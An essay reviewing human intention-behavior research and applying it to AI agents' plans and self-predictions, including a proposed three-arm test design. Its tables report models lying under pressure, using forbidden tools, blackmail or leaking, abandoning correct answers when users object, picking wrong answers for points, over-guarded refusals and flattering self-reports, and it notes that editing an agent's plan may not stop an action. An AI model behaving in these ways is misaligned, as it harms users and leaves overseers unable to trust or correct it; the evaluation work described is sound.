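In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. About 48% said they would, and 31% agreed when the charity later asked them. Among people who had not been asked for a prediction, only 4% agreed to the same request.

Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". They also show how a study can underestimate the gap between words and behavior. Among the people who made predictions, 48% said they would agree and 31% did, so a researcher who followed only them would find a gap of 17 percentage points. Only 4% agreed without making a prediction, which means the forecast was 44 points above that baseline and making the prediction closed more than half of the gap.

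The question-behavior effect is the change in people's behavior that comes from asking them about it. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz and colleagues, 1993) found that asking people whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer made them more likely to buy one. The effect on computer purchases was stronger among people who had never owned a computer. In a 2006 study, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

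The effects in these examples are larger than usual. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 people and found an average effect of 0.24. On the same scale, the effect was about 0.42 in the exercise study and about 1.3 in Sherman's charity experiment.

Even 0.24 is probably too high. Wood and colleagues included only published studies, and the least precise studies tended to have the largest effects. This pattern often means that small studies with weak results were not published. A standard correction, which adds estimates for 18 missing studies, reduced the average to 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21). If half of a group would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises that to about 61%, and an effect of 0.15 raises it to about 57%.

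Wood and colleagues also compared different kinds of tests.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people to predict their behavior | 85 | 0.29 |
| Asked about intentions only | 15 | 0.12 |
| Laboratory | 44 | 0.38 |
| Field | 72 | 0.17 |
| Self-reported behavior | 38 | 0.19 |
| Objectively measured behavior | 76 | 0.25 |
| Risky or undesirable behavior | 18 | −0.05 |

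Intention questions on their own had no statistically significant effect on behavior. They may still affect it, since the difference between intention and prediction questions was not significant either. All the studies that asked only about intentions took place in the field, and most had a long wait before researchers measured behavior. Both features are associated with smaller effects. The result for objective measures shows that asking people questions changes how they behave, not only how they say they behave.

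Psychologists disagree about why asking people about a behavior changes it. One explanation is that the question brings people's attitudes to mind, so they act on them more. Another is that people feel uncomfortable if they say they will do something good and then don't. A third is that imagining an act makes it easier to do later, or makes it seem more likely. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these, but their test was indirect. For example, they had to rate how uncomfortable the participants in each study would probably have felt, so their weak results don't rule out any of the explanations.

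### Customers who were never asked

Nearly every study of how well intentions predict behavior begins by asking people what they intend. If being asked makes people act more consistently with their answers, these studies will overestimate the correlation between intention and behavior in people who were not asked.

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz measured this in a 2005 study, which they summarized for the website MarketingProfs. They needed to know the intentions of people nobody had asked, so they estimated those intentions in three steps.

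1. They surveyed one group of customers and worked out how intentions varied with demographic details and past behavior.
2. They used that pattern to estimate intentions in both the surveyed group and a similar group outside the survey.
3. They calculated how well the estimated intentions predicted purchases in each group.

Using estimated intentions for both surveyed and unsurveyed customers, even where real answers were available, kept the comparison fair. Across three studies, of a French online grocer, car purchases and computer purchases, the correlation between estimated intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among surveyed customers. At the grocer, each extra point of estimated intention on a five-point scale was associated with €52.71 more profit from a surveyed customer and €23.95 more from an unsurveyed one.

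If the same were true of the pooled correlation of 0.53, the correlation for people outside a study would be about 0.34, and intention would explain 11% of the variation in their behavior instead of 28%. There is no good reason to assume that the shopping result applies to the same degree in health. The method also captures only the part of people's intentions that their background and past purchases can predict. But the result shows that the correlation among people who answered a questionnaire can be a poor estimate of the correlation among people who did not.

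Asking customers about their intentions made those with positive intentions buy more and those with negative intentions buy less. In a group with equal numbers of both, average sales might not change, even though each customer's purchases had become easier to predict. Most tests of the question-behavior effect compare only averages, so they would miss this change.

To account for the survey's effect on what customers buy, Chandon and colleagues recommend leaving some customers out of the survey and comparing their purchases with those of surveyed customers. Testers of AI agents can similarly leave the request for a plan out of some runs and compare how the agents behave.

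### A plan that stays in the context

An AI agent's plan usually stays in its context, unlike a person's answer on a questionnaire form, so it works as an instruction as well as a forecast. A model's questionnaire answers can have the same effect. In work by Kocielnik and colleagues, models resisted the user's opinions after answering questions about independent judgment in the same conversation.

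A plan and an action can then match closely even if neither is good. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid against each other in auctions and write a short plan before every bid. Each auction had three bidders, who each had a private value for the item, between $0 and $49, and submitted one sealed bid. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid.

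The best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30. Bidding $27 wouldn't lower the price you pay, because that depends on the other bids. But you would lose to anyone who bid $28, when you could have won and gained $2.

Zhu and colleagues tested four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, chosen because they still made enough mistakes to study. All four tended to bid too low. When a plan named an amount, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model. The most common plan was to bid slightly less than the item was worth to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in an auction where winners pay their own bid, but not in this one. Many of the errors were therefore already in the plans, which the models followed closely.

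However, a correlation of 0.97 still allows for differences of several dollars between plan and bid, because the items' values varied widely. A bidder whose item is worth $45 will both plan and bid far more than one whose item is worth $5, so the two amounts would correlate strongly even if bids strayed somewhat from plans. If planned amounts were as spread out as the values, a correlation of 0.97 would allow a typical difference of about $3.60. The average bid was only $3.20 away from the item's value, so differences of that size could account for much of the bidding error. Better evidence that bids followed plans is that between 83% and 98% of them were above, below or equal to the item's value as planned. The share of bids that matched the planned amount to the dollar would be clearer evidence than either figure.

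The experiment also separates a plan's proposals from its stated reasons. The researchers added different explanations to the rules and looked at how the bids and the wording of the plans changed.

| What the researchers added | Change in the plans' wording | Average error in bids |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the bid decides who wins but not the price | None of 600 plans repeated the point | $3.20 to $1.95 |
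| A description of what happens after winning and losing | 33.0% to 32.7% stated the payment rule correctly | $3.20 to $1.29 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | 2% to 43% discussed the worst case | $3.24 to $3.07 |
| A request to think about the other bidders | 27.8% to 42.7% discussed the other bidders | $3.16 to $3.93 |

The two explanations that improved the bids barely changed the measured reasoning in the plans. (The improvements were statistically significant on their own, but just missed the threshold after a correction for all 20 comparisons in the study.) Asking the models to consider the worst case changed their reasoning a great deal but had almost no effect on the bids. Since bids stayed close to the amounts in the plans, the better explanations presumably changed how much the models planned to bid without changing how they justified those amounts.

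Errors were about $1.40 smaller when the plan stated the payment rule correctly. This correlation doesn't show that making models recite the rule would improve their bids, because a model may be more likely both to state the rule and to bid well on some values than on others. The correlation between intention and exercise has the same weakness.

Zhu and colleagues scored the reasoning by searching for keywords, which misses unusual phrasings. A language model independently labeled 2,573 of the plans, and its labels agreed only moderately with the keyword scores (kappa = 0.55). The plans were also only about 70 words long, so they may not show everything the models understood. Because every bid came with a plan, the experiment can't show whether the models would have bid differently without writing one.

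### A decision that comes before its announcement

The grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues produced two results that seem to conflict. The model's choice of move followed even transplanted reasoning, which suggests that the text controls the choice. Yet the choice was usually settled long before it appeared in the text.

In the transplant experiment, the researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this with 396 pairs and forced the model to choose. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in that position only 13% to 17%. The transplanted reasoning had more influence than the map in the prompt, which was still correct.

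The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added one sentence claiming that its second-favorite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its favorite move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The timing results come from unaltered reasoning. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from an average of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. It rose in almost the same way in the text before the model first described a move as a decision. On average, the most probable move changed six times before it settled.

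These results are consistent because the model's preference depends on all the text so far, and most of that text comes before the announcement. By the time the model writes that it will go left, it has already written about where the key is and which cells are walls. Those earlier sentences can be enough to settle the choice. When they are, the announcement has no effect on it, but different earlier sentences could have led to a different choice.

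The text as a whole can influence the action even if the sentence stating the decision has no effect. Inserting a contrary sentence shows that such a sentence can change the choice, but not that the model's own announcement was necessary. To test that, a researcher would delete the announcement, let the model continue and see whether it still made the same choice.

A person or program that waits for the agent to announce its move learns about the move late. Editing only the announcement to remove the move may not prevent the agent from making it.

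The model, gpt-oss-20b, chose one move at a time without access to its earlier moves. An agent listing steps for a long task, by contrast, may write "fix whatever the test reveals" before running the test, so it can't already have chosen a particular repair. Plans for later steps might therefore influence actions more than announcements of the next move do, provided the plans are still in the context when the agent reaches those steps.

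### An experiment with three arms

A tester can randomly assign runs of the same tasks to three conditions to separate how well a plan predicts an agent's behavior from how much the plan changes that behavior by acting as an instruction.

- **No plan requested:** The agent gets the task and starts work.
- **Plan kept:** The agent writes a plan, which stays in its context while it works.
- **Plan removed:** The agent writes a plan. The tester saves a copy, deletes the plan from the context and lets the agent start work.

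The tester then compares how often each arm succeeds, or how often it performs a particular step, such as running the tests.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Plan kept and no plan requested | The total effect of asking for a plan and leaving it in the context |
| Plan kept and plan removed | The effect of having the plan in the context |
| Plan removed and no plan requested | The effect of anything that the request left behind |

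Comparing people who stated an intention with people who were never asked for one measures the question-behavior effect, because people remember answering a questionnaire after it is taken away. An agent's plan can be removed completely. Writing the plan doesn't alter the model itself, so if the tester restores the context exactly as it was before the request, the agent is in the same position as one that never planned. The two groups should then give the same results, apart from chance. If they don't, some trace of the planning remains, such as a copy of the plan in a notes file. If the tester deletes the plan but leaves the request for it in the context, the comparison measures the effect of the request.

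The tester can still score the agent's actions against the removed plan. Suppose agents carry out 80% of their planned steps when they can see the plan and 60% when they can't. Having the plan in the context then accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 60 come from what the model tends to do on such tasks anyway. Chandon and colleagues had to estimate the intentions of customers they hadn't asked, but here the tester has the actual plan and knows that the agent couldn't see it.

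An operator who reads a plan to predict what the agent will do needs the 80% figure. The 20 points matter more for someone who wants to control the agent by editing its plan, because an agent that would take a step anyway may well take it even after it is deleted from the plan.

Oota and colleagues' experiment already includes two of the three arms. Having its own plan in context barely changed DeepSeek-V4's success rate. Like the survey of customers, though, the plan might have made each run more consistent with what the agent had said without changing the average result.

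Many models plan in their private reasoning without being asked, so the runs where no plan was requested may still contain many plans. If they do, the comparison will underestimate the effect of planning. Telling the model not to plan would introduce another instruction, so it is probably better to leave those runs alone and report how many contain a plan.

A plan also makes the context longer, and extra text can affect an agent regardless of its content. The neutral sentences in the grid experiment changed nearly a tenth of the model's choices. A fourth arm can check for this by giving the agent a different workable plan of about the same length for the same task. If agents carry out the steps found only in the plan they were given, its content is influencing their behavior.

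Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If agents succeed half the time without a plan, and a plan has an effect as large as the one Wood and colleagues estimated for questions after correcting for missing studies, their success rate would rise to about 57%. A tester would need about 800 independent runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running the same tasks in all three arms and comparing the results task by task usually reduces this number, because some tasks are much harder than others.

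## What an intention predicts beyond past behavior

People who exercised last month usually intend to exercise next month, and most of them do. Researchers who ask about intentions and later count exercise sessions will therefore find a strong correlation, even if the stated intentions only reflect a routine that would have continued anyway. The past-behavior confound is the error of attributing to intentions predictive power that comes from earlier behavior.

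Weinstein (2007) argued in *Misleading tests of health behavior theories* that correlational studies make health behavior theories look more accurate than they are, especially for repeated behaviors such as dieting, exercising or taking medication. Many people who answer a questionnaire about these behaviors already have a routine. Someone who has swum every Tuesday for years will strongly agree that she intends to swim next Tuesday, but researchers learn little from her answer that they couldn't learn from her attendance record.

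### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely intention and behavior move together among people with the same past behavior. Researchers first predict each person's intention from their past behavior and keep the error, which is the part of the intention that past behavior doesn't account for. They do the same for later behavior, then correlate the two sets of errors. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

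partial r = (r between intention and behavior − r between intention and past × r between past and behavior) / √((1 − r² between intention and past) × (1 − r² between past and behavior))

Suppose intention correlates with later behavior at 0.50, past behavior correlates with later behavior at 0.60, and intention correlates with past behavior at 0.70. The partial correlation between intention and later behavior, controlling for past behavior, is then (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.08 / 0.57, or about 0.14.

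Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses the other available predictors. In one example, intention alone explains 25% of the variation in later behavior, past behavior alone explains 36%, and the two together explain just over 37%. Asking people what they intend therefore adds about one percentage point to what past behavior already explains.

### When habit outweighs intention

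One reason past behavior predicts so well is habit. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, define habits as tendencies to respond that context cues trigger automatically because they were present when the person responded in the past. Someone who puts on a seat belt whenever she sits in a car doesn't need to decide each time. Ji and Wood (2007) quote Harry Triandis, who proposed in 1977 that intention alone controls a new behavior and that habit probably takes over once a person has done it many times.

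Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, tested this idea by pooling earlier studies in two groups. The first group covered things people can do every day or week in stable settings, such as wearing a seat belt or attending class, and the second covered things they can do only once or twice a year in changing settings, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot. The first three rows below give the paper's average correlations for each group, and the last two give partial correlations calculated from those averages.

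| Correlation between | Frequent acts, stable settings | Rare acts, changing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Past and later behavior | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Intention and later behavior | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Intention and past behavior | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Intention and later behavior, at the same level of past behavior | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Past and later behavior, at the same level of intention | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Intention correlates with behavior about equally for frequent and rare acts. But much of the correlation for frequent acts overlaps with past behavior, while nearly all of it remains for rare acts after accounting for past behavior.

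The partial correlations are rough, because the averages come from slightly different sets of studies and only five studies in each group correlated past behavior with later behavior. Habit may not explain the whole difference, because two years of flu shots provide only two occasions. That is a much noisier record than two weeks of seat belt use, and noise lowers a correlation.

*Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) cites several other studies in which past behavior was the main predictor of habitual acts and intention was the main predictor of new ones. A much larger synthesis, *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), supports only part of this pattern. It pooled 267 studies that measured habit more directly, mostly by asking people how automatically they do something. Habit predicted behavior better for frequent acts in stable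 settings (a coefficient of 0.257) than for other acts (0.180). Intention predicted both kinds of behavior about equally well (0.298 and 0.308). This comparison held habit constant but not past behavior, so it doesn't directly test the difference in the table.

Hagger and colleagues included past behavior only when they analyzed all the studies together. Each coefficient below is the number of standard deviations by which behavior differs when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay the same.

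| Predictor of later behavior | Without past behavior in the model | With past behavior in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.317 | 0.215 |
| Habit | 0.246 | 0.124 |
| Past behavior | — | 0.330 |
| Variation explained | 18% | 24% |

Adding past behavior to the model cut intention's coefficient by about a third and habit's by half, but both still predicted behavior. The total link between past and later behavior was 0.488, of which 0.097 ran through intention and 0.060 through habit, both measured by questionnaire. The remaining two-thirds or so ran through neither. Either the questionnaires miss much of what makes a habit, or past behavior reflects more than habit and intention.

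### Is past behavior a cause?

Ajzen has long argued that past behavior doesn't belong in a causal explanation. Ouellette and Wood describe his 1987 example that saying a person arrives on time because she is punctual isn't very illuminating. Whatever led people to act before, such as a friend who picks them up or a pool near work, may still lead them to act now. Past behavior stands in for all these causes, which may include the intention itself.

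A woman decides in January to run every Tuesday and doesn't change her mind. That decision is why she runs in both February and March. If researchers compare her only with people who ran equally often in February, they remove part of the effect of her intention.

In the earlier example, if a stable intention were the only cause of both past and later behavior, the two would correlate at 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. They correlate at 0.60, so habit or circumstances appear to matter too. But if the intention questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.58, intention could be the only cause and still produce all three correlations. Past behavior would then be a better sign of people's real intentions than their answers, and holding past behavior constant would make intention look like a weak cause when it was a strong one. Intention questionnaires are usually more reliable than that, so intention is unlikely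 to be the whole explanation.

Errors in the record of past behavior have the opposite effect, because the analysis then controls for only part of the routine. If that record had a reliability of 0.80 and the other measures were perfect, correcting for the errors would reduce the partial correlation from 0.14 to about −0.05. Modest changes in measurement can eliminate a partial correlation this small or increase it considerably.

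The partial correlation between intention and behavior, controlling for past behavior, measures how much intentions add to a forecast, but it is a poor guide to whether they cause the behavior. A gym with complete attendance records may predict visits almost as well without asking members what they intend, even if their intentions cause every visit. Experiments that changed people's intentions are better evidence about causes, and they found a modest effect on behavior.

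### The equivalent of past behavior for a language model

A person can build a habit by repeating an act, but using a language model normally doesn't change its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. If a model behaves alike in two separate runs with no shared notes or memory, its behavior in the first didn't cause its behavior in the second. Ajzen's objection therefore applies more fully to models than to people. A model's closest equivalent to a habit is a way of working learned in training, such as the usual steps that some coding agents follow even without a plan.

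A tester still needs a baseline for behavior, because a model can forecast itself correctly just by describing what most models do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar built several such baselines and compared them with what models said about themselves. They tested six small to mid-size models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested the larger models both with reasoning off and with low reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

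In their test of giving in to users, for example, the model answers multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and after each correct answer the user insists that another option is right. The share of correct answers that the model abandons is its measured rate for that subject. The model also predicts how often it would change its answer in such situations. The predicted and measured rates are then correlated across 23 subjects set aside for the final test. A high correlation would mean that the model can predict in which subjects it is most likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which doesn't distinguish between them and counts as a correlation of zero.

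The other evaluations work similarly, but with situations instead of subjects. The table shows the average correlation between measured behavior and predictions from three sources.

| Behavior | Model's answer from a description | Model's answer after seeing the exact items | Other models' measured behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
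| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
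| **Average** | **0.04** | **0.24** | **0.53** |

### Controls for noise and general knowledge

A low correlation might only mean that the measured rates were noisy. With 20 questions per subject, a model's rate will vary by chance, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation such a forecaster could reach, which they call the noise ceiling, by taking the square root of the reliability of the measured rates, as in the attenuation formula. They excluded any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.50 (a ceiling of about 0.71). Predictions from the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain their low correlations.

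The researchers also had to leave out cases in which a model never misbehaved, because a correlation requires variation. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.5 ever chose blackmail, leaking or lethal inaction in the test situations. A prediction of 0% throughout would have been correct for either model, but the analysis would not have counted it. The results therefore show whether models can predict where they are more likely to misbehave, but don't test predictions that they never will.

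The other controls test whether correct predictions depend on information about the particular model. They include the two mentioned earlier, which compare a model's answers about itself with answers about AI agents in general and with the average of other models' answers about themselves. If a model has special information about itself, its own answers should predict its behavior better than either. The researchers also gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the tested model's record in some situations and asked it to predict the tested model's behavior in the rest.

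| Information available | Model's answer about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 for AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for the separate model |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 for AI agents in general; 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. With the exact items, the estimated difference between the two was −0.03, with an uncertainty range of −0.10 to 0.03, so self-knowledge may give a small advantage but not a large one. The models' answers also fitted other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27).

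The average correlation rose to 0.22 when models instead saw descriptions of two situations and had to say in which they were more likely to act. A model can't answer 0% every time in this format, so the correlation of 0.04 partly reflects a tendency to deny bad behavior, as well as a lack of knowledge about it.

### What the self-reports add

Other models' measured behavior correlated at 0.53 with a model's behavior and predicted it far better than the model's own answers did. This baseline has an advantage because it uses real results from the same situations, while the model's answers are guesses. A developer who already has those results needs to know how much the model's answers improve the prediction.

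Blandfort and Pawar calculated the partial correlation between models' answers about what they would do and what they did, holding other models' average behavior constant. It was 0.04 for answers based on a description (uncertainty range −0.06 to 0.14), so these answers may add nothing. It was 0.12 for answers based on the exact items (0.05 to 0.20), which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the remaining variation. Even this small contribution may not come from self-knowledge, since a model might notice something about the items that would improve predictions for any model.

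The baseline works best where models behave alike. Nearly all models score poorly on the same subjects, so little about a particular model's accuracy is specific to it. In contrast, about 97% of the reliable variation in breaking airline policy was specific to the model, and other models' behavior was useless as a predictor. Self-knowledge could have helped most here, but the correlations for the models' answers were only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 with the items. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because each correlation came from seven situations and the models saw only the start of a long conversation with the customer.

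Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their answers from a description were 0.02 ahead of the smaller models' answers, with a range of −0.12 to 0.17. That range includes improvements large enough to be useful, so we can't tell from this experiment whether self-knowledge grows with scale.

### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know how they tend to behave, developers could try teaching them. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models agreed with statements in many categories, then trained each model to predict its own rates. They tested the predictions on 40 categories left out of the training, using each model's tendency to say yes. This is how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

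After training, all four models predicted this tendency much better, but the training had also changed the tendency itself. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions correlated at 0.949 with its old behavior and at 0.851 with its new behavior, so it had partly learned to describe how it behaved before training. A developer who compared the predictions only with the training records would overestimate how well the model predicted its new behavior.

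The size of the problem varied by model. Gemma-4-31B's behavior changed by only 0.05 on average, and its predictions fitted the old and new behavior equally well. Llama 3.3 70B's behavior changed by 0.27. The researchers say that its predictions, too, partly reflected its old behavior, but in their data the predictions correlated more strongly with the new behavior (0.934) than with the old (0.736).

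Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate without improving its self-knowledge. After training, Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22, but predictions of its behavior based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13. Training had made Llama behave more like the other models, so any general description fitted it better. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge. The improvements also didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations.

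Training a model on a record resembles human habit more closely than ordinary use does, because training changes the model's weights. Repeating the process might eventually make the model's behavior stable enough to match its description, but these experiments included only one round.

### Models that predict their own answers

Other researchers have found better evidence of self-knowledge by asking narrower questions. In *Looking inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own response to a particular prompt, such as its second word. A model predicted its own responses better than did a second model trained on records of those responses. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some access to themselves that outsiders lack. Blandfort and Pawar consider the second model a weak comparison because it was trained on only a limited number of examples.

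*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in models with no special training. The models tried to predict one of the first ten words of a response, or which side they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. They also tried to identify which of several wordings had produced a response, and to guess a secret word from clues the same model had written. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Overall, they did better on their own responses than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage).

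A model can have this advantage even with little information about itself. To predict its answer to a question, it has to process the question, which starts the same computation that would produce the answer. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when they had models predict how well another named model would do on knowledge questions. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results better than those of the named model (0.28 against 0.21). This result comes only from the data they used to develop their methods, and the self-specific advantage in that data mostly disappeared in the final test, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

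The ethical dilemmas raise a similar doubt. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues found that, in a different model, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2's predictions may have been closer because it analyzed the dilemmas more carefully, not because it could foresee its own decisions.

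### One answer and a rate

A diner can predict which dish she will order by looking at the menu and choosing, but to say how often she orders fish, she has to remember many meals or guess. Similarly, a model can use the prompt to predict a single answer. No single prompt shows how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations, and it has no memory of earlier runs to count. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why training improves predictions of single answers more than predictions of rates, though they haven't looked inside a model to check.

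Accurate predictions of individual answers can also give useless estimates of rates. Suppose a model abandons 30% of its correct answers in physics and 10% in history. If it always predicts that it will keep its answer, it will be right for 80% of an equal mix of these questions. But its predicted rate of abandoning answers is 0% in both subjects, so a developer can't use the predictions to tell which subject needs more attention.

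Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference by training models as Binder and colleagues had. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always guessing the most common answer. Its self-reported rates hardly improved; the average correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for three other models were similar, so success at predicting the next answer is poor evidence that a model can describe its general tendencies.

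The distinction doesn't explain all of the results. When models saw the exact items, they also made one prediction at a time, and the researchers averaged the predictions into a rate, but these rates correlated with behavior at only 0.24. Many of the items involved pressure from a user or a long series of actions, and behavior in those situations may be much harder to predict than the second word of a reply.

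### Self-predictions and plans

All these statements are self-predictions, not plans made during a task, so their weak results don't show that plans predict badly. But plans need the same kind of baseline. Suppose a coding agent ran the tests in 80% of its past runs, and 90% of its plans included testing. It ran them 82% of the time when the plan included testing and 60% of the time when it didn't. Testing is the more likely outcome in both cases, so someone who reads the plan should always predict it and will be right 80% of the time, the same as someone who ignores the plan and always predicts testing.

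Knowing the plan does not make these yes-or-no predictions more accurate, but it could still help an operator decide which runs to check, because the agent skips the tests in 40% of the runs whose plans leave them out and in 18% of the other runs.

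## Whether a stated intention is sincere

Suppose three people each say they will give $50 to a food bank, and none of them does. Anna meant to give and forgot. Ben thinks of himself as generous and agreed without much thought, although he has ignored every such appeal for years. Carla had already decided not to give, and said yes to end the conversation. A researcher who compares what they said with their bank statements will find the same gap for all three.

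Someone who wants to close the gap needs to know why Anna, Ben and Carla each said they would give but didn't. A reminder would probably work for Anna, whose intention was honest. It would do little for Ben, who was describing himself flatteringly, and nothing for Carla, who was misleading the person who asked. A forecaster could correct for Ben's answer by looking at his record. Correcting for Carla's is harder, because she may change what she says once she knows someone is checking.

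Research on the intention-behavior gap mostly assumes that people, like Anna, sincerely intend to do what they say they will. Calling someone who doesn't follow through an "inclined abstainer" assumes that they did intend to act. The assumption is reasonable when an anonymous questionnaire asks about exercise, since people gain little by lying. It is less safe when the question is about generosity or honesty, or when a listener will act on the answer.

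A stated plan is only text, so reading it can't settle whether an AI agent's plan is sincere. As a working definition, testers can call a statement insincere if an earlier record from the same run contradicts it. They can apply this definition only if they collect records from before the statement.

### Flattering predictions in people

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished two forms of it in 1984. Impression management means shading an answer for an audience, and self-deception means believing a flattering account of oneself. Anonymity should reduce impression management, but it can't correct a belief that someone sincerely holds. Some researchers have convinced participants that a machine could detect their lies. If participants then admit to more bad behavior, they had probably been hiding something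 they knew.

*Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, a 2000 paper by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, provides the best-known evidence that people sincerely overrate their own generosity. Before a charity flower sale at their university, 83% of students predicted that they would buy at least one daffodil, and they predicted that 56% of other students would. The two predictions couldn't both be right on average, because each student is also one of the "other students". Only 43% bought a daffodil, so the students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and everyone else by 13.

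Epley and Dunning found similar results in other situations. Two further studies suggested that this happens because people use information about how most people behave when they predict what others will do, but ignore it when they predict their own behavior. A student who learns that fewer than half of students buy flowers may lower her estimate for her classmates but not for herself, because she knows that she means well, even though her classmates also mean well.

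*Strangers to Themselves* found a similar shift in language models, which gave lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. Testers can therefore ask a model about other models as well as about itself, though the less flattering answer isn't necessarily accurate.

### What models say about themselves

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with the choices they made. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements, and the average rating was 5.65, or 77.5% of the way up the scale. The models also faced 17 choices, three times each, such as whether to keep $10 or split it with someone anonymously. They picked the generous option 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism by 11.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 7.1 to 16.7.

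The two percentages measure different things, however. Rating yourself 6 out of 7 for altruism isn't a prediction that you will act generously 83% of the time. A model that rated itself 6 and then chose the generous option every time would seem to underestimate itself by 17 points. Epley and Dunning avoided this problem by counting the same act they had asked students to predict.

The choices were also hypothetical, and the model was told it was advising a friend. In one scenario, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help. A model that recommends waiting may be giving sensible advice, but its answer is scored as selfish.

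The correlation between self-ratings and choices was 0.36, with a range of −0.04 to 0.66. It doesn't depend on how Andric converted the scale. The study included only 24 models, which is too few to tell whether the self-ratings are useless or fairly informative.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used questions written for language models, such as whether they add disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered 300 items 30 times each, always in a new conversation. This matters because, in earlier work that Contreras cites, models' answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more flattering as questions accumulated in one conversation.

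To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about which models had more of each trait.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
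|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsiveness** (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| **Deference** (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| **Guardedness** (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| **Boldness** (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| **Verbosity** (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

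People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were barely related to either set of ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because the human ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

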